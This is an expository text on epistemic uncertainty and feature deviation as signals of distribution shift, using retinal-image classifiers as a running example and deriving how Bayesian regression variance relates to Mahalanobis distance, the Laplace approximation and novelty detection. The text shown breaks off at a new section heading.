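# Epistemic uncertainty and feature deviation as signals of distribution shift

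## Epistemic uncertainty, training coverage and distribution shift

People train a machine-learning model on a fixed set of examples, then apply it to new inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the training examples and the new inputs, which may come from another hospital or camera, or show something the examples never contained. An ordinary classifier does not warn of this, because it divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of labels for any input of the right format. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods try to provide a warning, usually by computing one number per input and flagging the input when that number passes a threshold.

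Two quantities often serve as that number. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to what the model has not learned, which more suitable data could reduce. Feature deviation is how far an input's features are from those of the training data under some stated measure. An input's features are the vector of activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes) at a chosen layer, usually the last layer before the output. Computing the features takes a single run of the network, while estimating epistemic uncertainty often takes many, so feature deviation is a convenient substitute. How reliable a substitute it is depends a good deal on the kind of unfamiliar input.

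### Three unfamiliar photographs

Suppose a classifier assigns each fundus photograph (a picture of the retina) one of nine labels, such as glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy or healthy. Its training images all came from one model of camera. It then receives three difficult images. The first shows a condition that is on the list but so rare that the training set contained only a dozen examples. The second shows an ordinary case of diabetic retinopathy photographed with a different make of camera, and the third shows a dog.

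An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, even if it is a rare case. The rare condition is in-distribution because it appears in the clinic about as often as it did in the training set. Its coverage is thin, however, and a dozen images leave much uncertain about where the condition begins and ends. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) builds a test on this kind of scarcity. Scans of healthy or mildly affected retinas are easy to obtain, but scans of severe diabetic retinopathy are not, so the benchmark trains models on images graded moderate at most and tests them on the severe grades. Because the training set contains no severe cases, the test involves a distribution shift. Thin coverage and distribution shift have distinct definitions, but a dataset can move gradually from one to the other as training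 examples become scarcer.

The new camera is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the distribution of labels given an input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Such a shift may or may not reduce a classifier's performance. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained classifiers on Canon photographs from a Brazilian collection and tested them on Nikon photographs from the same collection. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For diabetic retinopathy, the change of camera made almost no difference (0.940 on Canon, 0.946 on Nikon). For haemorrhage, AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.569, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. The camera may not be the only cause of this drop, since specialists had rated 18.6% of the Nikon images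 as inadequate, against 8.8% of the Canon ones, and the data do not allow the effects of camera and image quality to be separated.

The dog is a case of semantic shift, the appearance of classes that the model was never trained on. The model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether an input belongs to such a class. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and receives a bird. The network will very likely not assign equal probability to the two classes. The bird's features fit the cat class badly, but they may fit the dog class worse, in which case the network assigns most of the probability to "cat".

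In the simplest sense, an OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data, so both the dog and the Nikon photographs are OOD. The dog is far OOD because it clearly does not resemble the training data. A retinal disease missing from the list of nine would be near OOD because the optic disc and blood vessels look the same as usual and only the lesion is new. Definitions of near and far vary. *COOkeD* (2025) reserves "near" for inputs with only semantic shift and "far" for inputs that also have a large covariate shift.

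*COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied so heavily on covariate shift that their performance dropped significantly when the test included such images as in-distribution. The choice of convention depends on whether the purpose is to detect new classes or to detect failures, a distinction *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) draws. A new-class detector should ignore a Nikon photograph of a haemorrhage, whereas a failure detector should flag it. Detection work also reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one, but the figure means little unless the reader knows which images were counted as OOD.

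### Ignorance and ambiguity

Aleatoric uncertainty, the counterpart of epistemic uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. For example, if a blurred photograph of the optic disc is compatible with both early glaucoma and a healthy eye, another ten thousand blurred photographs will have the same mixture of labels. A classifier that assigns each diagnosis a probability of 50% has already learned all it can from such photographs.

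The rare condition is different because a few hundred more examples could resolve the uncertainty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes aleatoric uncertainty as having several plausible answers and epistemic uncertainty as having several plausible models. Many functions fit the training data about equally well but disagree where the data are sparse. The added data must be "suitable", as the definition says, because a million more Canon photographs of healthy eyes would barely reduce uncertainty about the rare condition. A new camera can raise both kinds of uncertainty. In Tang's data, the image field was inadequate in 15.84% of the Nikon photographs and 4.76% of the Canon ones, and no amount of training can recover a lesion that is outside the frame.

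If epistemic uncertainty means that many different models are plausible, the obvious way to measure it is to collect several and compare their predictions. An ensemble consists of copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights, often with a different order or split of the data. Every copy fits the training images, but their predictions can differ on other images. Dropout sampling instead uses a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. If it stays on after training, repeated runs on the same photograph use different parts of the network and give somewhat different predictions. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, were early to apply dropout sampling to diabetic retinopathy, and found that diagnosis improved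 when the uncertain photographs went to a physician. Both methods are approximate, because a handful of trained copies, or one network with parts switched off, gives only a small and somewhat arbitrary sample of all the models that would fit the data.

Given several predictions, entropy separates disagreement from shared doubt. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $c$ runs over the labels. It is 0 bits when one label has all the probability, and for two labels it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50–50. Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the predictions of $N$ models and $\bar p$ their average. Then, in the form that Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use for retinal classifiers,

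$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)}_{\text{expected entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and it estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information estimates the epistemic uncertainty. It is the average number of bits one would gain about the label by learning which model was right.

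Suppose that two models look at a photograph and have to choose between glaucoma and healthy. One predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total is 1 bit. Each model taken alone is fairly sure of itself, with an entropy of

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

and the mutual information is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the conflict between the models. Now let both models predict (0.5, 0.5). The average is the same and the total is again 1 bit, but the expected entropy is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. Anyone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell the two photographs apart, although in one case more training data might help and in the other it probably would not.

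Mutual information measures disagreement, so it misses errors that the models share. If both models assign probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) to the picture of the dog, the total uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and the mutual information is 0. Shared errors are a greater danger when the ensemble members have much in common. Jebeli and colleagues built their ensemble from five output layers on top of one frozen network (its weights stay fixed), so all five layers receive the same features. The layers cannot disagree about any property of an input that those features don't capture.

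Their benchmark covers more than 242,000 fundus photographs from 32 datasets, and no method was best throughout. Methods that need more computation did not consistently beat the model's highest predicted probability. For glaucoma with a general-purpose vision network, for example, they withheld the most uncertain images first and tracked the error rate on the rest. The average error was 0.078 when they ranked images by highest probability and 0.106 when they ranked them by the ensemble's spread. This tests how well the methods catch mistakes on the listed diseases and includes no unrelated images, such as photographs of dogs. The result still counts against treating an ensemble's spread as the gold standard for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

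### Less data and other data

If epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty match their definitions, shrinking the training set or testing on unrelated images should raise epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. Kendall and Gal (2017) tried both in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* One of their networks estimated the depth of every pixel in a photograph, and another labelled every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road or pavement.

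For the epistemic part they ran dropout sampling fifty times and took the variance of the results. For the aleatoric part in the depth task, the network itself put out a variance $\sigma^2$ alongside each depth estimate $\hat y$. No one labels the noise in a photograph, so this output had to come from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In its Gaussian form the loss for a pixel with true depth $y$ is

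$$\frac{(y - \hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 .$$

A large $\sigma^2$ shrinks the penalty for an error but adds to the second term, so it lowers the loss only where errors are persistently large, such as at the edges of objects or on reflective surfaces. The figures below are averages over all pixels in a test set. Make3D is a set of photographs with laser-scanned depths, CamVid consists of road scenes, and NYUv2 consists of indoor scenes unrelated to either.

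| Task | Training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (variance) | quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| | half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| | all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| | quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| | all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling (aleatoric: entropy; epistemic: variance × 1000) | quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
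| | half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| | all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| | quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| | all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The depth results are close to the textbook pattern. The network trained on a quarter of the data had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on Make3D, nearly three times the 2.78 of the network trained on all of it, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed. On the unrelated indoor scenes, the epistemic variance of the network trained on all the data rose to 4.87 and its aleatoric variance fell slightly.

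The labelling results are less clear. Epistemic variance gave a strong signal, almost nine times higher on the indoor scenes than on the road scenes. But the aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, which is hard to reconcile with Kendall and Gal's own summary that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set. A likely reason is that the aleatoric estimate is also the output of a trained network, which has to extrapolate on indoor scenes. Mucsányi and colleagues regard separating the two kinds of uncertainty as an open research problem. The training data also have to be suitable, since four times as many road scenes did not lower the road-scene network's epistemic variance indoors (10.9 with a quarter of the data, 11.8 with all of it).

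### Ignorance, origin and unusual features

In the depth results, the network trained on a quarter of the data had a higher epistemic variance on photographs from its own distribution (7.73) than the network trained on all the data had on photographs from a different distribution (4.87). No single cut-off on epistemic variance could therefore separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs for both networks.

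People who build detectors tend to conflate three claims that such numbers show to be distinct. "The model has high epistemic uncertainty here" is a claim about a model and its training data, and retraining can make it false. "This input comes from another distribution" is a claim about the input's origin and does not depend on the model. The dog is foreign to the clinic's data whichever network is running. For this reason, Mucsányi and colleagues warn against treating epistemic uncertainty and OOD status as interchangeable, though they accept OOD detection as a rough test of an uncertainty estimate. "The features are unusual" is a claim that one network's representation of the input lies away from the training manifold, the region of feature space that the training inputs occupy, which is often close to a surface of lower dimension. Using a different layer or distance measure can change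 whether the features count as unusual.

High epistemic uncertainty often accompanies poor training coverage and distribution shift, and a study closely related to the running example shows how strong the association can be. In *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on nine retinal categories, without using an ensemble. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each category, and the uncertainty score is 9 / (total evidence + 9), so an image that yields no evidence scores 1. With one fixed threshold, the system flagged 9.75% of the ordinary test images and 23.22% of images of the same conditions from another source. It flagged 86.67% and 82.27% of the images in two sets of diseases outside the nine categories, and 96.18% of 17,125 everyday photographs. The rates were higher for images less like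 the training data, as one would hope, but about 650 everyday photographs still received confident retinal diagnoses.

Another of their test sets held images of the nine known categories with early or ambiguous signs. The system flagged 47.55% of them, even though none belonged to a new class. The high scores may reflect real ambiguity, thin training coverage of early disease, or a shift in how the disease looks, and the score alone can't be used to tell which. A flag also doesn't mean the network made an error, since it had correctly classified nearly two thirds of the flagged images in that set. A clinic would also want to treat flagged images differently depending on what they show. It should send an image of a rare condition to a specialist and then add it to the next training set, but it can simply discard an image of a dog.

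An input can also come from another distribution without causing high epistemic uncertainty. Tang's Nikon photographs did come from another distribution, but the classifier had evidently learned what it needed for diabetic retinopathy. Its good ranking does not prove low uncertainty, but it does show that the shift had not made the ranking worse. Similarly, a well-known condition in an oddly lit photograph may have unusual features and still get the same label from every plausible model. A tenth disease, on the other hand, may have features like those of glaucoma, because training on nine labels gave the network no reason to separate the two. Epistemic uncertainty, origin in another distribution and unusual features are therefore different properties, and they provably require different scores. Feature deviation is still worth measuring because, for some simple models, a formula ties epistemic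 uncertainty directly to distance from the training features.

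## Why uncertainty grows with distance from the training features

The formula is exact for Bayesian linear regression on fixed features. Suppose the last layer of the retinal network predicts a single number, such as the severity of diabetic retinopathy, and the earlier layers are frozen, so every photograph has a fixed feature vector $\phi$. The last layer multiplies the features by weights $w$ and sums the results. Ordinary regression finds the single set of weights that best fits the training data, while Bayesian regression produces a probability distribution over weights. The epistemic uncertainty about a photograph is the spread of its predictions across that distribution.

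### Deriving the variance

The model for the severity grade $y$ is

$$y = w^\top \phi + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad w \sim \mathcal N(0, \alpha^{-1} I).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise in the grading, with variance $\sigma^2$. The last expression is the prior, the distribution over weights before any training. Precision is one divided by variance, so a large prior precision $\alpha$ keeps the weights close to zero.

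Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the features of the training photographs, and let $\mathbf y$ be the vector of their grades. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the grades:

$$p(w \mid \Phi, \mathbf y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf y - \Phi w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2}{2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the result is again Gaussian. Its quadratic part is $-\tfrac12\, w^\top(\alpha I + \Phi^\top\Phi/\sigma^2)\,w$, and the matrix in the brackets is the precision of the weights after training. The inverse of that matrix is their covariance, so the prediction $w^\top\phi$ has variance

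$$v(\phi) = \phi^\top\left(\alpha I + \frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}\phi .$$

The total variance of a new grade is $\sigma^2 + v(\phi)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the aleatoric variance and $v(\phi)$ is the epistemic variance. The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) gives the full algebra.

The term $\alpha I$ is the precision that every weight has before training. The term $\Phi^\top\Phi/\sigma^2$ is the precision that the training data add, and it grows with every example. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ reduces the influence of noisy grades. The epistemic variance therefore depends on the noise, so the two kinds of uncertainty are not perfectly separate even here. The $\phi$ on either side of the inverse selects the combination of weights that applies to the new photograph.

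### One direction at a time

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$, the principal directions of the training features. Let $m_j$ be the mean squared activation along direction $q_j$, which is the average of $(q_j^\top\phi_i)^2$ over the training photographs. In these directions the matrix inverse reduces to ordinary division:

$$v(\phi) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(q_j^\top\phi)^2}{\alpha + n m_j/\sigma^2}.$$

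In each fraction, the numerator is the squared distance that the new features extend along one direction, and the denominator is the precision of the weights along that direction, which is the sum of the contributions from the prior and the data. The variance is therefore high when an input's features extend far in a direction where the training features hardly varied.

Suppose $\sigma^2 = \alpha = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$. The mean squared activation is 1 along one direction, perhaps the visibility of blood vessels, and 0.001 along another, perhaps a lesion that almost no training image shows. The first direction has a precision of $1 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}001$, so a feature vector of length 1 along it has a variance of 1/1,001. The second has a precision of $1 + 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 2$, so a vector of the same length has a variance of 1/2, about 500 times as large.

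The length of a feature vector alone is therefore a poor guide to uncertainty. A vector that extends 3 units along the first direction has a variance of $9/1{,}001 \approx 0.009$, while one that extends 0.3 units along the second has a variance of $0.09/2 = 0.045$, about five times as large.

Adding 98 photographs of the lesion, each with an activation of 1 along the second direction and none along the first, raises the precision of the second direction from 2 to 100 and lowers its variance from 1/2 to 1/100. Adding 98 ordinary photographs instead, with the same mean squared activation of 0.001 as before, would raise the precision only to 2.098 and leave the variance at 0.48. Suitable additional data are therefore those with large activations along the uncertain direction.

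More data can't raise the variance $v$ in this model, as long as the features and $\sigma^2$ stay the same. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995) prove this in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*. They also work out $v$ for an input space divided into separate bins, each with its own feature that equals 1 inside the bin and 0 elsewhere. With a vanishing prior, $v$ in each bin depends on the data only through the number of examples there, $n_i$. It equals $\sigma^2/n_i$, the usual variance of an average of $n_i$ noisy measurements.

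For smoother features, the count becomes approximate. Williams and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a mixture of two bell curves and fitted models with 16 Gaussian, sigmoid or polynomial features. Where data were plentiful, $1/v$ closely followed the density of the training points. The approximation fails where data are sparse, because predictions there depend on training points spread over a wide range of inputs. A detector of unfamiliar inputs operates mostly in sparse regions, so it can treat a high $v$ as a sign of poor coverage but should not use $v$ to estimate density.

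### Mahalanobis distance and leverage

Subtract the training mean from all features, so that they are centred and their covariance matrix is $\Sigma = \Phi^\top\Phi/n$. The epistemic variance is then

$$v(\phi) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\phi^\top\left(\Sigma + \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{n} I\right)^{-1}\phi \;\xrightarrow{\;\alpha \to 0\;}\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,D^2(\phi),$$

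where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean in which each direction is scaled by how much the training features vary along it. For a given training set $\sigma^2/n$ is a constant, so ranking inputs by epistemic variance and ranking them by Mahalanobis distance give the same order. The distance is to a single overall mean, whereas detectors for classifiers often measure the distance to the mean of each class.

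The prior matters most where data are scarce. Without it, the two variances in the example would be 1/1,000 and 1, so the prior barely changes the first variance but halves the second. If the training features don't vary in some direction, as must happen when there are more features than examples, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the distance is undefined. The prior keeps the variance finite, at $1/\alpha$ for a unit vector in that direction. Programmers often add a small constant to the diagonal of a covariance matrix to make the inversion stable. This amounts to choosing a prior, and the constant affects the scores most in the directions that reveal unfamiliar inputs.

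Statisticians have long used the same quantity, called leverage, to check regressions. The leverage of training example $i$ is $h_i = \phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$, and with a vanishing prior its epistemic variance is $\sigma^2 h_i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 for training examples, and its sum over the training set is the number of weights $d$. The average over $n$ examples is therefore $d/n$, and a common rule of thumb is to flag any example with more than twice the average. The same formula can give values above 1 for new inputs.

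Leverage also equals how much an example's fitted value changes when its own label changes by one unit. Suppose that only one training photograph has any activation along a certain direction. Its leverage is 1, because ordinary regression can set the weight for that direction to match the photograph's grade exactly, whatever the grade is. The error on that photograph is then zero, even though the weight is based on a single grade that may be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty about cases similar to a rare training example can therefore be high even when the training error on that example is low.

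With a prior, the leverages sum to less than $d$. Williams and colleagues show that the average variance over the training points is $\sigma^2\gamma/n$, where $\gamma$ is the effective number of weights. In the two-direction example, the data supply 1,000/1,001 of the precision along the first direction and 1/2 along the second, so $\gamma \approx 1.5$. The variance averages about 0.0015 over the training photographs, compared with 0.5 for a unit vector along the rare direction.

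### The same variance in a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. After training, the variance at a new input $x$ is

$$k(x,x) - \mathbf k^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k,$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and $\mathbf k$ those between the new input and each training input. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. With the kernel $k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x')/\alpha$ this expression equals $v(\phi)$, so Bayesian linear regression is itself a Gaussian process.

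Other kernels correspond to other notions of distance. A popular kernel, the squared exponential, is $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert x - x'\rVert^2)$. With a single training example and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.5 at the example, 0.82 at a distance of 1 and 0.99 at a distance of 2, and it levels off at the prior value of 1. A detector built on this kernel therefore can't rank very distant inputs, though this ranking is rarely needed. In the linear model, the variance has no ceiling, and doubling the length of a feature vector quadruples its variance.

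The kernel also has a length-scale, which determines how quickly the variance grows with distance from the training features. Increasing it from 1 to 3 lowers the variance at a distance of 2 to 0.68. The chapter *Regression* fits one set of points with length-scales of 0.3, 1 and 3. The error bars widen rapidly away from the data with the shortest, while the model with the longest treats much of the signal as noise. The training labels are clearly most probable under the model with a length-scale of 1, the value used to generate the data. So even in a Gaussian process, where the variance formula contains no labels, people usually need labels to choose the distance measure.

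### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats the features as fixed. In a real network they are learned from the same labels, and many other settings of the earlier layers would have fit those labels about as well. The variance $v$ leaves out that uncertainty. It is also the same for any two inputs with the same features, so under feature collapse a tenth disease can get as low a variance as glaucoma.

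The variance formula also assumes that the true relationship is linear in the features and that the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. Williams and colleagues note that a wrong model adds a third component to the error, which they set aside but which can be large. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model fits a straight line. With enough data, the fitted line is flat at 1/3, so its prediction at $x = 3$ is too low by about 8.7. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a vanishing prior, the epistemic variance there is $(1 + 27)/1{,}000 = 0.028$, a standard deviation of 0.17, so the prediction is off by more than fifty standard deviations. The variance is useless as an error bar at this point, but it is still 28 times as high as at the centre of the data. It therefore ranks the distant input as less familiar,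 and a detector needs only that ranking.

The formula for the variance $v(\phi)$ also does not include the training labels $\mathbf y$, although they affect the best-fitting weights. Shuffling all the severity grades would make the predictions worthless, but every variance would stay the same for the same features and $\sigma^2$. An analyst would estimate a larger $\sigma^2$ from the shuffled grades, but with a vanishing prior that multiplies all the variances by the same factor and does not change their order. Because $v$ can be computed without labels, a hospital that already has a network can compute it from unlabelled photographs, which is convenient when labels are expensive.

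It also means that a stray training example lowers uncertainty along its feature direction. If one photograph of a dog were accidentally included in the training set, it might have an activation of 10 along a direction that no retinal photograph uses. With $\alpha = \sigma^2 = 1$, the variance of a unit vector along that direction would then drop from 1 to 1/101, whatever the photograph's label. Williams and colleagues discuss this weakness for isolated data points and attribute it to the assumption of constant noise, because a single example provides little evidence that the noise near it is as low as elsewhere.

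The variance can also be misleadingly low for features near zero. If $\phi = 0$, then $w^\top\phi = 0$ for every $w$, so all models make the same prediction and the variance is zero. This is harmless when the features are centred, because zero is then the training mean. But activations often pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their mean is usually well above zero.

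A feature with a training mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a mean squared activation of $5^2 + 1 = 26$. Again let $\alpha = \sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$. Without centring, an average photograph has a variance of $25/26{,}001 \approx 0.001$, and an image with no activation has a variance of 0, although it lies five standard deviations from the training mean. After centring, the average photograph has a variance of 0 and the image with no activation has $25/1{,}001 \approx 0.025$. A bias, an extra weight on a constant feature of 1, has nearly the same effect as centring. If its prior is flat, the variance is the centred value plus $\sigma^2/n$. Some OOD inputs do have unusually small features, so anyone who computes this score should check that the features are centred or the model has a bias.

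### From regression to classification

A classifier predicts categories, so the noise is no longer Gaussian and the distribution over weights has no exact formula. The Laplace approximation replaces that distribution with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian's precision is the curvature of the training loss, including the prior, at those weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data have determined that weight well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) study the approximation applied to the last layer alone, which requires no retraining, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*.

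For two classes, let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of the first class for training example $i$. Taking the second derivative of the loss gives the precision

$$A = \alpha I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

and the variance of the classifier's raw score is $v(\phi) = \phi^\top A^{-1}\phi$. This is the regression formula with $p_i(1-p_i)$ in place of $1/\sigma^2$, so examples no longer count equally. One with $p_i = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, and one with $p_i = 0.99$ has a weight of 0.0099. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 examples of unit activation along a direction, the precision is 251 if the classifier is undecided about all of them, 10.9 if every $p_i$ is 0.99 and about 2 if every $p_i$ is 0.999.

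This is because larger weights classify well-separated examples just as correctly, so those examples do little to determine how large the weights should be. The labels now have an indirect influence through the fitted probabilities. If a network is almost certain about every training image, $A$ is close to $\alpha I$ and $v$ is close to $\lVert\phi\rVert^2/\alpha$. The score then measures only the length of the feature vector and no longer reflects how the training features are distributed.

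To turn the variance into a probability, Kristiadi and colleagues use

$$p(y = 1 \mid \phi) \approx s\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(\phi)}}\right), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of trained weights. A raw score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when the variance is 0 and 0.79 when it is 20. A raw score of 0 still gives 0.5, so in the two-class case the correction never changes which class the network picks.

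The correction addresses a flaw in ordinary ReLU networks, which are almost always highly confident far from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Because the network is piecewise linear, multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually makes the raw scores grow in proportion, and the top probability approaches 1. Under the Laplace approximation, the square root in the denominator grows in proportion too, so the confidence levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that its limit is at most $s\big(\lVert\mu\rVert / \sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}\big)$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

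This bound can be very loose. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$ and $\lambda = 1/1{,}001$, as along the well-covered direction in the example, the bound is $s(101)$, which is effectively 1. How far the confidence falls depends on the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues choose the prior variance so that the network's confidence stays high on held-out images similar to the training data and is low on random noise.

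The experiments used four image datasets with more than two classes, a case the proof does not cover. The table shows the AUROC for the ordinary network's confidence, then for the last-layer Laplace approximation. The noise images are random pixels multiplied by 2,000, which puts them far outside the range of any real image.

| Training images | Other datasets | Scaled noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | letters 0.892 → 0.920; clothing 0.974 → 0.982 | 0.001 → 0.096 |
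| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | house numbers 0.958 → 0.964; scenes 0.919 → 0.927 | 0.109 → 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 0.954 → 0.972; scenes 0.955 → 0.973 | 0.119 → 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of object) | house numbers 0.788 → 0.804; scenes 0.810 → 0.826 | 0.028 → 0.999 |

The ordinary networks did far worse than chance on noise because they were more confident about it than about real images. The approximation fixed this on three of the four datasets. It made a modest gain of 0.006 to 0.028 on real images from other datasets, which a clinic is much more likely to receive than pixels multiplied by 2,000. The choice of prior also helps the approximation on the noise test, because the prior already uses random noise as its example of unfamiliar input.

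On MNIST the last-layer method failed on noise, while a version that approximates the distribution over all layers reached 0.973. This suggests that the uncertainty missing from the last layer was in the earlier ones, which the last-layer method treats as fixed. The full version is much slower, however, taking 151 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the plain network.

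Kristiadi and colleagues also trained networks with a Gaussian process as the last layer. These networks scored 0.986 at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, but only 0.631 at separating CIFAR-100 from house numbers, where the plain network scored 0.788. A last layer with a distance-based variance therefore does not guarantee good detection.

### Using the variance as a model of the data

If $v(\phi)$ is low where there were training data and high elsewhere, it can describe the data by itself, without a prediction task. Queißer, Tani and Steil (2025) develop this idea in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Gradient in Spaces of Random Projections*. They pass each input through a single layer of sigmoid units (which map any number into the range from 0 to 1) with random weights that never change, so the features are literally fixed, as the derivation requires.

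The nonlinear layer is essential because variance computed directly from centred inputs is always lowest at their mean. For training points arranged in a ring, the empty centre would therefore have the lowest uncertainty. With many random features, the low-variance region can follow the ring. Sigmoid outputs are also always positive, and with enough of them the feature vectors all have about the same length, so an input cannot get low variance just because its features are near zero.

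Queißer and colleagues describe the directions with little training variation as novelty detectors, because departures along them dominate the sum. With too few features, some departures from the training data do not raise the variance. In a demonstration with one input and three random features, the variance fell again as the input moved away from the training data on one side. Adding features makes it more likely that a departure shows up along at least one direction.

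Because $v$ is a smooth function of the input, gradient descent on $v$ can also move an unfamiliar input to a nearby familiar one. Queißer and colleagues use this to fill in missing values. They treat $x$ and $y$ as one joint input, hold $x$ fixed and adjust $y$ until the variance is low. On three small curve-fitting problems, their method overshot less between and beyond the training points than ordinary Bayesian regression with the same random features.

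Because precision is additive, they can also remove data by subtracting its contribution. Removing the 98 lesion photographs from the earlier example would lower the precision from 100 back to 2. Subtracting examples that were never in the training set can produce a negative precision, which is meaningless. In their test on ring-shaped data, simple subtraction worked when the removed examples came from the training distribution, but it destroyed the representation when they came from a more spread-out one. A gradual procedure that gives less weight to unfamiliar examples solved the problem.

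The variance is less accurate as a model of density. Queißer and colleagues sampled points from five Gaussian clusters and used the curvature of $v$ to estimate each cluster's shape. They compared the result with the true distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. When the clusters were equally common, the divergence was 0.22, compared with 0.14 for a standard Gaussian mixture model. When they were not, it rose to 0.51, compared with 0.18. The method made the more common clusters look larger. This fits the formula, because extra examples in a cluster lower the variance around it as well as within it.

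Queißer and colleagues compared the variance with five standard outlier detection methods on ten benchmark datasets. The variance had the highest AUROC on four, including 0.92 against 0.76 for the next best on a dataset of glass samples, and tied for first on a fifth. On another of the four, it scored only 0.54, but every other method did worse than chance. It came last on a hepatitis dataset, with 0.75. The comparison may overstate its relative performance, because they searched for the best settings for their own method but used automatic settings for the others. The task also differed from OOD detection because the unlabelled training data already included the outliers, so each outlier had lowered the variance at its own position before the method scored it.

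## Choosing a representation in which unfamiliar inputs stand out

The variance formula takes the features as given, but whether unfamiliar inputs stand out depends on which network produces those features, how it was trained, and which layer they are read from.

### Missing features and small norms

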